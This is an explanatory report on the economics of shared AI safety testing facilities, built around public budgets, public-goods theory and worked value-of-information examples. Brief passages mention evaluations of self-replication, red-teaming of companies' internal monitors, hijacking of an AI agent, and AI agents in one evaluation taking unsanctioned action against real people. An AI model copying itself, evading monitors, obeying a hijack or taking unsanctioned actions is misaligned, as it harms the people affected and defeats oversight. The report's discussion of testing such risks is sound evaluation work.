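# How to Value Shared AI Safety Testing Facilities

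## What is shared AI evaluation infrastructure, and why does no price show its worth?

Shared AI evaluation infrastructure consists of tests, software, computing, secure premises and expert staff that more than one organisation can use to assess AI systems. An evaluation is a structured trial in which an evaluator gives an AI model a set of tasks, records what it does and scores the result. The aim is to learn what the model can do, such as break into a computer network, or whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. The companies that develop AI models run many evaluations themselves. Governments have also set up public bodies to evaluate models, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency.

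Taxes fund these bodies, which give much of their work away, so there are no sales an economist could use to measure its value. An appraisal instead estimates social value, which is the sum of gains to everyone affected minus all costs, whoever bears them.

### The parts and their users

Software is the easiest part to share. In April 2024 AISI published the code of Inspect, a framework for evaluating large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. According to AISI's *Blog*, Inspect covers prompting, the use of tools, conversations of several turns, and marking by a second model. Evaluators who use it write the tasks and the marking rule but don't have to program these features again.

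Test suites run on top of such software. AISI released Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests, in November 2024. A single suite can be narrow. RepliBench, from 2025, for example, measures whether a model has the abilities it would need to copy itself and keep running without human help.

Question-and-answer tests don't reveal some abilities, so evaluators build simulated networks, called cyber ranges, where a model can attack computers without touching anyone's real systems. AISI built two and tested seven language models on them to see how far each could get through a long sequence of attack steps. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations.

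Testing a model before the public can use it requires the developer's cooperation. AISI and its US counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 a month later, both before deployment. Microsoft, Google and xAI have since agreed to submit models for similar testing, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

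The infrastructure also includes people. AISI's Control Red Team, for example, attacks the systems that AI companies use internally to monitor their own models, and tells the companies which attacks got through. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, told ITPro that testing for national security risks depends on expertise "uniquely held by institutions like CAISI in the US and AISI in the UK". Microsoft is a partner of both institutes, so it has reason to praise them, but it also does a great deal of its own testing and was conceding that it could not do this part alone.

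The infrastructure serves several kinds of users. Developers receive results about their own models. Institutes in different countries work together. For example, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, and AISI has agreements with bodies in France, Canada and Australia. University researchers and small firms can download the open tools without permission. The owner doesn't have to be a government. MLCommons, a non-profit to which Microsoft contributes, maintains a family of safety and security tests called AILuminate.

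### What governments spend

AISI's current budget is a little lower than the commonly used figure. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reports that the institute received £240 million from the British government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. The department that funds it, DSIT (2025), lists £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 only, then £60 million in each of the four years to 2029/30, which add up to the £240 million. DSIT describes its figures as a guide and AISI's funding as enough to maintain current operations.

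In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). ITPro's account of the Budget, *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026), gives the same figure. Reid's *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (2026), as printed in Business Standard, gives the package in euros, but this is a mistake. It converts 100 million to $134 million, which is the value of £100 million at the exchange rate in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. HM Treasury doesn't say what period the £120 million covers. Spread over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise the institute's funding from £60 million to £100 million a year, but that is only one possible reading.

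Sources support the figure of "about $10 million a year" for CAISI. Congress's explanatory statement for fiscal year 2026, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, allows "up to $10,000,000" for the centre, within at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI. Members of the House repeated the $10 million figure in a letter to appropriators, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) give a slightly higher base in *NIST Budget Update*, which shows CAISI's funding rising from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in the 2027 budget request. That increase is only a request, and in November 2026 AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* still put the allocation at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British budget. That ratio is consistent with DSIT's figure of £60 million, or roughly $80 million. AP also reports that the centre has been renamed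 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though CAISI remains the more familiar name.

Larger sums are under discussion in Washington. In June, a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A bill he co-wrote includes $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian business daily Vedomosti. Congress had not passed it by late November.

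The job of the UK's Centre for AI Measurement is to help firms and researchers develop sound tools for checking AI systems. The National Physical Laboratory, which keeps the country's measurement standards, leads it. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means* puts total government funding at £10.5 million but doesn't say how many years that covers, so it can't be compared with AISI's £60 million as an annual figure. DSIT's spending plan has no separate line for the centre, so the £10.5 million figure relies on ITPro's report.

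Such budgets show what a facility costs and are not even a rough measure of its worth. Within one year, American officials and legislators named budgets of $10 million, $28 million and $100 million for the same centre, while the good that a given test does stayed the same.

### From a test to a benefit

A test result does good only if people act on it. This takes four steps: someone makes a finding, someone else learns of it, a decision changes, and people avoid a harm or can safely use something they would otherwise have left alone.

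In July 2026 AISI compared the cyber abilities of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Suppose the head of security at a hospital group had scheduled her repairs on the assumption that attackers would get free use of each new capability after about eight months. After reading the comparison, she reschedules them for five months, and an intrusion that would have succeeded in the interval fails.

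Only the finding in this story is real. This is fairly typical of the evidence, because an institute can list its findings but can't easily observe the decisions that outsiders make in response to them.

When evaluators find a fault in an unreleased model, its developer gains first, because it can repair the fault before customers or attackers encounter it. Other evaluators gain if they can reuse the method. Once the finding is shared, regulators can better decide where to direct their limited attention, firms that deploy AI learn which product suits which task, and insurers can price a policy they might otherwise have refused to write. Institutes abroad learn something they would have had to find out for themselves. An appraisal should count these gains only so far as they change a decision, so it should count nothing for a regulator who reads a report and carries on as before.

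The benefits of a test finally reach the public, including patients whose records stay private and customers whose bank keeps working. Most of them have never heard of the test. Many live in other countries, since developers sell the same model around the world. Whether an appraisal should count them is a question of standing, the rule for whose gains and losses matter. Some gains could also be counted twice. If the hospital has insurance, the loss it avoids and the claim its insurer avoids are the same money.

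The steps multiply, so a weak one drags down the total. Take some invented numbers. An institute makes 20 serious findings a year. Someone able to act learns of 80% of them, a quarter of those change a decision, and in half of those cases the harm really would have happened otherwise:

$$20 \times 0.8 \times 0.25 \times 0.5 = 2$$

In this example, the institute helps avoid two harms a year when 80% of its findings reach someone able to act on them. If it stops publishing and that share falls to 40%, it helps avoid only one, with the same staff, tests and budget. This could happen, since AP reports that CAISI has stopped making its research public and that Congress began asking why in August 2026.

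### Putting the gains into money

Economists add up gains to a developer, an insurer and a patient by converting them into willingness to pay, which is the most that a person or organisation would give up to have the benefit. The measure gives more weight to rich people and large firms because they can offer more, but it also covers benefits that nobody buys.

What people are willing to pay for something differs from what is actually paid when there are externalities, meaning effects on people who had no part in the decision. Suppose a test costs £5 million and has an even chance of preventing an attack that would do £20 million of damage. Its expected benefit is £10 million, twice the cost. But if the developer would bear only £2 million of the damage, in lost business, and other people would bear the rest, the test is worth only £1 million to the developer. A developer that considers only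 its own finances will not run it.

An appraisal also needs a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the facility, because only the difference counts as a benefit. If a developer's own staff would have found the same flaw a week later, the public institute's contribution is finding it a week sooner. If Crampton is right about unique expertise, almost no national security testing would happen without the institutes, so nearly all of its benefit is attributable to them. They account for much less of the benefit of testing for ordinary faults, which Microsoft does anyway.

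Costs and benefits arrive in different years, and a pound next year is worth less than a pound today. Present value makes them comparable by dividing each year's sum by a discount factor:

$$PV = \sum_{t} \frac{B_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here $B_t$ is the sum that arrives after $t$ years and $r$ is the yearly discount rate. AISI's planned spending is £60 million a year for four years. If the money is spent at the start of each year and the rate is 3.5%, the present value is 60 + 58.0 + 56.0 + 54.1, or about £228 million, against £240 million undiscounted. Hypothetical benefits of £80 million at the end of each of those years would have a present value of about £294 million. The benefit-cost ratio is discounted benefits divided by discounted costs, here 1.29. A ratio above one means that measured benefits exceed costs.

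The £80 million is made up, and the result depends heavily on what we assume would have happened without the facility. If half of those benefits would have happened anyway, the ratio falls to 0.64 and the facility fails the test.

The average return on public research tells us almost nothing about the value of one institute that tests AI models. In the same document that sets AISI's budget, DSIT estimates that each pound of public research and development generates £8 of net benefits in the long run. Applying that estimate to AISI's £240 million would give £1.9 billion, but the £8 is an average over all public research, from universities to the weather service.

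### Samuelson's condition and the incentive to let others pay

How much testing should there be? For an ordinary good, the market gives a passable answer. A loaf that one family eats is gone, so each family buys bread until another loaf is worth no more to it than the price. A public good differs in that one person can use it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. A published test suite fits this description well, because a thousand evaluators can each run the whole suite at the same time.

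The economist Paul Samuelson worked out in 1954 what follows. Since everyone uses the same unit, its value to society is the sum of what it is worth to each of them. Society should therefore go on providing more until the sum of everyone's marginal willingness to pay, their willingness to pay for one more unit, equals marginal cost, the cost of producing that unit:

$$\sum_i MWTP_i(q) = MC(q)$$

where $q$ is the quantity provided and $i$ runs over everyone who benefits. Take three beneficiaries, an AI developer, a hospital group and an insurer, and let each published test suite cost £180,000 to build. Each further suite covers a less pressing risk, so all three value it less. The figures are illustrative, in thousands of pounds.

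| Suite | Developer | Hospital group | Insurer | Sum | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 200 | 150 | 100 | 450 | 180 |
| 2nd | 160 | 120 | 80 | 360 | 180 |
| 3rd | 120 | 90 | 60 | 270 | 180 |
| 4th | 80 | 60 | 40 | 180 | 180 |
| 5th | 40 | 30 | 20 | 90 | 180 |

The sum meets the cost at the fourth suite, so four is the right number. The four suites together are worth £1.26 million and cost £720,000, a net gain of £540,000.

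Left to themselves, the three end up with one suite when there should be four. The developer builds the first because that suite is worth more to it than it costs. It doesn't build a second, which would cost £180,000 and be worth only £160,000 to it, and the other two value a second suite even less. The net gain is £270,000, half of what was possible, and most of it goes to the hospital group and the insurer, who pay nothing.

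An agreement to share the cost also runs into trouble, because each party can gain by understating what testing is worth to it. An official might ask all three for their valuations, build suites for as long as the stated values cover the cost, and charge each party, for every suite, its stated value of the last one. If everyone is honest, the hospital group pays £60,000 for each of four suites. It pays £240,000 for £420,000 of benefit, a gain of £180,000. If it claims instead that testing is worthless to it, the other two parties' valuations still justify three suites, and it gets £360,000 of benefit for free, twice its gain from honesty. The developer and the insurer also do better by claiming that testing is worthless to them, but if all three do so, no suites are built. Economists call this free riding. It requires no bad faith, only that parties notice a suite will be there whether or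 not they contribute.

Real funding shows something similar. AP reports that OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more support and more taxpayer money. The companies can hardly lack the money themselves. AISI's £60 million is less than 0.7% of Anthropic's operating expenses for the previous year, which CNA puts at more than $12 billion. But companies have a legitimate reason to hold back, since a testing body that depended on fees from the companies it tests would have trouble staying independent.

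Free riding is also far from total. A coalition of partners around AISI has put together £27 million for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in model credits, which allow free use of their models. Credits cost a developer less than their face value, and named partners get publicity that anonymous taxpayers don't. The simple model predicts less giving than actually occurs, but there is too little evidence here to say how much less.

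### Which parts are really public goods

The argument above fits published methods best. One person's use of Inspect, RepliBench or AISI's papers doesn't leave less for others, and once they are on the internet nobody can effectively withhold them. Test questions are a partial exception. A model trained on the answers will score too well, so evaluators keep some questions secret.

Ten regulators can read the report of a confidential test as easily as one, but the institute and the developer can decide that nobody else reads it. Society loses when they do, because another reader would take nothing away from those who already have the report.

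Staff time and secure computing are scarce in the ordinary way. A specialist who spends March on one company's model cannot spend it on another's. Deadlines make the shortage worse. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a June 2026 executive order directing US agencies to work out a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days with a new model before sharing it with other partners. If two developers finish in the same month, two teams have to be ready. Outside firms cannot easily fill in. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants the reviews to be mandatory, argues that they lack the capacity and the security clearances. Secure computing is also hard to set up at short notice. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations,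 and it has since tightened the environment for such tests.

A facility could in principle charge for the parts it can withhold, but the revenue would understate their worth. The first test suite in the table is worth £450,000 to its three users together. If the owner could lock it and sell access at a single price, all three would buy at £100,000, bringing in £300,000. At £150,000 the insurer would drop out and revenue would again be £300,000. At £200,000 only the developer would buy. No single price brings in more than two-thirds of the value, and any price above £100,000 excludes someone whose use would have cost nothing.

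Charging makes more sense for a week of a red team's time, because the team could spend that week on other work and a fee would direct it to the developers who need it most. The fee would also be some evidence of what the week is worth to the developer that pays, but it would not reflect what the week is worth to the hospital's patients, who take no part in the sale.

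## What does sharing save compared with everyone testing separately?

The simplest way to value a shared facility is to add up the money its users save by not paying for their own tests. This requires no opinion about how dangerous AI is.

### Avoided cost and replacement cost

Avoided cost is what users would have spent themselves but no longer need to. Replacement cost is what it would take to build the same thing again. If a test costs £4 million to build, its replacement cost is £4 million whether one developer uses it or fifty. Its avoided cost depends on how many of those developers would otherwise have paid for a similar test, and is zero if none would have.

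An appraiser can often estimate replacement cost from the accounts, but it measures the effort that went into a test rather than how useful the test is. If a team spends two years on a test it could have written in one, the replacement cost doubles. Avoided cost is closer to a true benefit because it depends on what users would have done without the facility, though someone has to work that out.

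*Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (Florio, Forte and colleagues, 2016) explains how to apply avoided cost to software that a research facility gives away. If users could have bought a commercial equivalent, the saving is its price. In the paper's hypothetical example, 20,000 people use a free data-analysis program and each saves about €2,000 a year, for a total of €40 million a year. If there is no equivalent to buy, the saving is the cost of developing the program, counted once for each organisation that wants to use it and could have written it. With 30 such organisations and a program that cost €20 million, the saving is €600 million before discounting. This assumes that each organisation would have spent €20 million, but some might not have been willing to pay that much.

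A shared tool saves users less when the alternative is cheap. *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider* (2016) values ROOT, a data-analysis program that the physics laboratory CERN gives away. A user who would otherwise have bought a commercial licence saves up to €17,000 a year, while one who would have used R, which is also free, saves nothing. Inspect also has free alternatives, such as HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness.

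### What an evaluation costs

Many of the published figures are for tests of AI agents, models that use tools and take many steps to finish a task. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, or sets of tasks with a marking rule. The agents made 21,730 attempts at tasks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The attempts cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each.

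*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a total cost of about $46,000 for 242 runs, each taking one agent through a whole benchmark. Running one agent through eight benchmarks cost a median of roughly $800. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) calls the $46,000 an independent reproduction of the leaderboard's figure, but it covers the leaderboard's own runs plus some later ones, so the two totals are not separate evidence.

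Harder tests cost more. The figures below for GAIA, MLE-Bench and PaperBench come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. The last figure comes from *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

| Test | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | One agent on questions that need web search and reasoning | $8 to $2,829 |
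| MLE-Bench | One agent in 75 data-science competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent replicating 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | GPT-6 Astra on 68 unsolved mathematics problems | Roughly $20,000 |

One run per task is often too few. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it must succeed on all eight of eight runs. Running everything on the leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all its attempts at the Erdős problems, and many of those attempts had bigger budgets than the scored run allowed. Research comparing many designs is also expensive. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports over 470,000 trials of agents that control robots, which cost more than $120,000 in model fees and used 28,000 hours of computing on specialised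 chips. At $2.50 an hour, the rate that *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* uses for such chips, the computing adds about $70,000.

Those sums leave out most of the human work. Setting up one benchmark could take an engineer a week before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software that cut the time to hours. A team that wanted all nine benchmarks could save up to nine weeks of an engineer's work.

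Evaluators may also need a human baseline, the score that people get on the same tasks. For RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each, or as many as 568 hours of skilled work. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* records a $70,000 grant that the funder Open Philanthropy recommended in March 2025. The funded work included a tournament to measure how well human mathematicians do on FrontierMath, an earlier Epoch AI benchmark. The grant also covered other testing, so the baseline cost only part of the $70,000.

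Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get round a model's safeguards, doesn't seem to have a published price. The nearest comparison is expert marking. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a project called First Proof, in which thirty referees reviewed 39 AI-written proofs. Each proof had two or three referees, which makes between 78 and 117 reviews. If each review took one day of an expert's time, at £600 a day, the round would cost about £47,000 to £70,000, and the organisers would have to pay that again for every new group of systems.

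### Which costs sharing can remove

Sharing mainly saves fixed costs, which stay the same however many models are tested. They include choosing the risk to test for, writing the tasks and the marking rule, building the software and measuring the human baseline. Model fees, computing and expert marking recur with each model. Some of the work of drawing out a model's abilities also recurs, because an evaluator may have to adapt the method to each model by trial and error (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*).

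Fixed costs recur. Software needs repairs when a developer changes how outside programs connect to its models, and test questions become less useful as their answers become public. Epoch AI (2026) reports that by 29 October 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the Erdős problems, all of which were open in August. Future models may learn those solutions in training, so Epoch AI will have to drop the affected problems from some comparisons.

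Evidence on what tests cost to build is poor. A LessWrong commenter called flying buttress used job advertisements to guess that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million, assuming about 1,000 problems at $300 to $1,000 each. But Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* puts the core of the benchmark at 300 problems. At the same rates, payments to the problem writers would total only $90,000 to $300,000.

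OpenAI commissioned those 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI may test any company's model on them and publish the score, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions. A rival that wants to run such a test privately therefore has to write its own and pay the fixed cost again.

### Eight developers and one test

Suppose eight developers each need a test that costs £4 million to build and £0.5 million each time it is run. These figures are invented, and the running cost is far above the model fees in the table, as it might be for a test that needs specialists and secure premises. If each developer builds and runs its own test, they spend 8 × £4.5 million, or £36 million. If they share one, they pay £4 million to build it, £4 million to run it eight times and perhaps £2 million for coordination, such as agreeing on the design and protecting each company's secrets. The total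 is £10 million, a saving of £26 million.

With $N$ users, a building cost of $F$ and a coordination cost of $C$, the saving is

$$S = (N-1)F - C$$

The running cost doesn't affect the saving, because everyone pays it either way. If the test instead cost £0.5 million to build and £4 million to run, separate testing would still cost £36 million, but sharing would save only £1.5 million. A shared bank of questions can therefore save much more than a shared red team that has to start again with each model.

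The £26 million is also correct only if all eight developers would have built the test, and some might not have because of free riding. The table shows the size of this effect in millions of pounds.

| Developers that would have built their own test | Spending avoided | Cost of sharing | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36 | 10 | 26 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

If only three developers would have built it, the net saving of £3.5 million understates the social value. The £10 million includes £2.5 million for running the test on the other five developers' models, but the net saving omits the benefit to those five. That benefit should be valued at what they would be willing to pay for this new service.

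The five would not have paid £4.5 million each for their own test, so a test is worth less than that to each of them. If they are willing to pay the £0.5 million running cost, it is worth at least that much. Their combined benefit is therefore between £2.5 million and £22.5 million, which puts the net gain between £6 million and £26 million. The top of that range is the net gain if all eight users would have built their own tests, so an appraiser who credits every user with the cost of a separate test is assuming the highest possible value for the five.

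If none of the eight developers would have built the test alone, a shared test saves nothing and costs £10 million. It could still be worth building, because its benefits only have to average £1.25 million per developer to cover its cost.

One way for an appraiser to find out which row applies is to check which developers had staff and a budget for such a test before the shared one existed. Asking the developers is less reliable, because a company that wants taxpayers to keep funding a free facility has a reason to exaggerate what it would otherwise have spent.

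The saving can also shrink even if the test stays just as useful. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) considers whether AI coding agents will make it cheap for firms to write software that they now buy. If agents cut the cost of building the test from £4 million to £1 million, the saving with eight builders falls from £26 million to £5 million. The fall would probably be smaller, because people would still have to check and maintain the code, and much of the cost of a good test is experts' time.

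### Sharing the results as well

Running costs fall too if several organisations need results on the same model and one publishes its results in full. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist each paying for largely the same evaluation, because earlier evaluators published a score without the detailed records others could build on. It argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all known ways of shortening tests combined.

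That is plausible for tests in which the agent has to train a model, since nobody has found a general way to shorten them. It doesn't hold for ordinary agent tests. Choosing tasks carefully cuts the cost of those by a factor of 2 to 3.5, by the article's own figures, while using a result twice only halves it. Some repeat runs are also worth paying for, because an agent's score can vary so much from one run to the next.

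### The value of open-source software

Open-source software, which anyone may use, copy and change, raises the same problem on a much larger scale. The economist Frank Nagle pointed out in an interview (GW OSPO, *Frank Nagle*, 2025) that free software has no price, and that its quantity is also unknown because nobody can count the copies in use.

Manuel Hoffmann, Nagle and Yanuo Zhou tried to get round this in a working paper, *The Value of Open Source Software*, by estimating what it would cost to have programmers rewrite the software. *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”* (Whitacre, 2024) reports their two main results. Rewriting the most widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company had to rewrite each package it uses, the cost would be $8.8 trillion, about 2,100 times as much. The larger figure is very uncertain, and *The Supply and Demand Side Economic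 Value of Open Source Software* (2024) gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

The $4.15 billion is a replacement cost, and probably an incomplete one. Models that estimate the cost of software from its lines of code leave out maintenance, as Osborne, Sharratt and colleagues note in *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024). Like the first row of the table above, the $8.8 trillion is an avoided cost that assumes every user would have built its own copy.

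Whitacre objects that companies would not do this, because if open-source software vanished, other firms would write substitutes and sell them. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou consider this case in an appendix. They assume a single firm rebuilds each package and charges for it, and arrive at $177 million. Whitacre infers that companies would spend almost nothing extra without open source. He is right that nobody expects the scenario behind the $8.8 trillion figure. But $177 million is less than one-twentieth of the cost of writing the code, so a firm would have to earn it year after year to make the work worthwhile. Customers also usually pay less for software than it is worth to them.

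For open evaluation software, the smaller figure is what a government would pay to rewrite a framework like Inspect if the code were lost. The larger is what all users together would pay if each wrote a private version. If such a framework cost £3 million to write and 500 organisations used it, the two figures would be £3 million and £1.5 billion.

A more realistic counterfactual gives a figure in between. Perhaps 10 large developers would have written a simpler version for £1 million each. Another 90 organisations would have switched to a rival free tool, and each would have spent £20,000 in staff time doing so. The other 400 would have gone without, and having the framework is worth £5,000 to each of them. The total is £10 million + £1.8 million + £2 million, or £13.8 million. That is more than four times what the framework cost to write, but less than 1% of £1.5 billion.

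Users of free software also take features they would never have paid for. Adamczewski and Bloom built the agent for FrontierMath Erdős with a ready-made Inspect component that lets a model delegate work and keep notes. They report that an earlier study of similar problems found such an agent no more accurate than a basic one, and that they included the component in case future models make better use of it. Without Inspect they might well have used a basic agent, so the avoided cost of that component is close to nothing. Other shared work probably saved them more. A public library maintained by Google DeepMind already contained 50 of the 68 problem statements in computer-checkable form, so they had to prepare only 18.

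### People who run no tests

Avoided cost measures the savings to organisations that would otherwise have paid for tests. It leaves out the benefit to the public when a developer fixes a fault.

Valuing a facility by avoided cost can make it look least valuable when it does the most good. Suppose testing leads each of the eight developers to repair a fault that would have cost outsiders £3 million. If all eight would have tested anyway, the avoided-cost calculation shows a net saving of £26 million, although the facility makes outsiders no safer. They may even be slightly less safe, if eight different tests would have caught faults that one shared test misses. If none would have tested, outsiders gain £24 million, but the calculation shows a loss of £10 million.

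## What is a test result worth to those who act on it?

Avoided cost leaves out the public's gain, which comes from better decisions. Decision theory has a standard way to value a result by the decisions it improves. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard Business School set it out in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961).

### The value of information

Someone has to choose an action without knowing the true state of affairs. Each action brings some loss in each possible state. Without more evidence, the best choice is the action with the lowest expected loss, which is the average loss weighted by the probability of each state. If a test result arrives first, the person can choose the best action for that result. The value of information is the difference between the two expected losses:

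$$V = \min_a E[L(a,\theta)] - E_x\left[\min_a E[L(a,\theta)\mid x]\right]$$

Here $a$ is the action, $\theta$ the true state, $L$ the loss and $x$ the test result. The person chooses one action in the first term but a separate action for each possible result in the second, where the formula averages over the results, weighted by their probability.

Perfect information reveals for certain whether a system has a particular flaw. Every real test misses some flaws and raises some false alarms, so it provides imperfect information, which only changes the probability that the flaw is present. The value of perfect information is therefore the most that any test for that flaw can be worth.

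The value of information is never negative, because someone who receives a test result can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. This value assumes that they use the result as well as possible. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that the value is therefore an upper limit on the benefit to someone who misreads the result or isn't free to act on it.

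### A model that may have a flaw

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. If the model is released with the flaw, society loses £500 million. The developer can first spend £60 million on safeguards that would remove any such flaw. These figures are invented.

Without a test, releasing the model has an expected loss of 10% of £500 million, or £50 million. That is less than £60 million, so release is the better choice.

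Suppose a test catches 80% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound models. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the flaw, and the test would flag 80 of them. It would also flag 90 of the 900 sound ones. Of the 170 flagged models, 80 (47%) would have the flaw. Of the 830 models that pass, 20 (2.4%) would have it. The losses below are in millions of pounds.

| Result | How often | Chance of a flaw | Expected loss if released | Cost of fixing first | Better choice |
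|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 17% | 47% | 235.3 | 60 | Fix |
| Negative | 83% | 2.4% | 12.0 | 60 | Release |

The expected loss with the test is

$$0.17 \times 60 + 0.83 \times 12.05 = 20.2$$

so the test is worth £50 million minus £20.2 million, or £29.8 million, before anyone pays for running it. With a perfect test, the developer would spend the £60 million only in the 10% of cases with a flaw. The expected loss would be £6 million and the test would be worth £44 million.

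All of the test's £29.8 million value comes from positive results. After a negative result, the developer releases the model, as it would have done without the test. A positive result saves £175.3 million on average, and 17% of tests are positive. An appraiser reviewing a year without a positive result would record no benefit, although each test was worth £29.8 million when the evaluators ran it.

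If $c$ is the share of flaws that the test catches and $f$ is the share of sound models that it wrongly flags, its value in this example is

$$V = 44c - 54f$$

as long as people act on the result. Each extra percentage point of flaws caught adds £440,000. Each extra point of false alarms costs £540,000, which is more, because sound models are nine times as common as flawed ones.

The value also depends on how likely people thought a flaw was before testing. The next table varies only this probability, with values again in millions of pounds.

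| Chance of a flaw | Best choice without a test | Value of this test | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 0 | 4.4 |
| 5% | Release | 11.9 | 22.0 |
| 10% | Release | 29.8 | 44.0 |
| 12% | Either | 37.0 | 52.8 |
| 20% | Fix | 25.6 | 48.0 |
| 40% | Fix | 0 | 36.0 |

The test is worth most when the chance of a flaw before testing is 12%, because releasing and fixing then have the same expected cost. At 1%, even a positive result leaves only a 7.5% chance of a flaw, so release is still right. At 40%, a negative result leaves a 13% chance, so fixing is still right. In both cases the result changes the estimated chance of a flaw but not the decision, so the test has no value. The main example uses 10%, which is close to the most favourable figure, so £29.8 million is a generous estimate for a test of this quality.

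The value of a test also depends on what testing the developer has already done. If the developer has run an equally good test itself and fixes whatever that test flags, a second test by a public institute is worth about £2.2 million, because it helps only in the rare cases where the first test missed a flaw. This figure assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently. If they miss the same flaws, the second test adds nothing.

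### When the developer bears little of the harm

The calculation so far applies to a decision-maker who cares about the whole £500 million of harm. Suppose instead that the developer decides, and would bear only 5% of the harm, or £25 million, but the full cost of fixing the model. After a positive result, its expected loss from releasing the model is 47% of £25 million, or about £11.8 million. Fixing the model costs £60 million, so the developer releases it anyway. The test is therefore worth nothing unless someone else can act on the result. A perfect test would be no better, because even a certain flaw would cost the developer only £25 million.

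The developer would fix the model unprompted only if it bore more than about 25.5% of the harm (£60 million divided by £235.3 million). Even then it would pay far too little for testing, because at a 30% share the test reduces the developer's own expected loss by £1.8 million and everyone else's by £28 million.

A regulator that can order a repair can restore the full £29.8 million. A court can do the same by making the developer pay for more of the harm, as can a large customer by refusing to buy until the developer has fixed the flaw. If a positive result leads to a repair only some of the time, the value falls in proportion, so an even chance of repair makes it £14.9 million.

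Developers' published policies don't help much in estimating that chance. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve AI companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" about major steps such as pausing development, and the researchers conclude that the commitments are too vague to predict what a company would decide. They assessed what companies had written, though, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies and governments do rely partly on evaluations when making important decisions about releasing models. The best evidence of how often they do so is what has happened after particular findings.

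### Findings that changed a safeguard

The most direct evidence of a test result's value comes from repairs in 2025. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two new security flaws. CAISI's staff at first thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

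It is hard to see what else could have caused such a specific repair so quickly. It is less clear what would have happened without CAISI. OpenAI might have found the flaws itself a month later, or a criminal might have found them first. The attack needed expertise in both conventional computer security and AI, which suggests that the flaws could have stayed hidden for some time.

AISI's work with OpenAI that summer is harder to assess. Between May and August it sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the safeguards against using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. Some led to changes in the product and others to further training of the systems that monitor its use. But OpenAI also had other testers, and its three testing campaigns took more than 5,000 hours, so nobody can say how much of the overall improvement was due to AISI.

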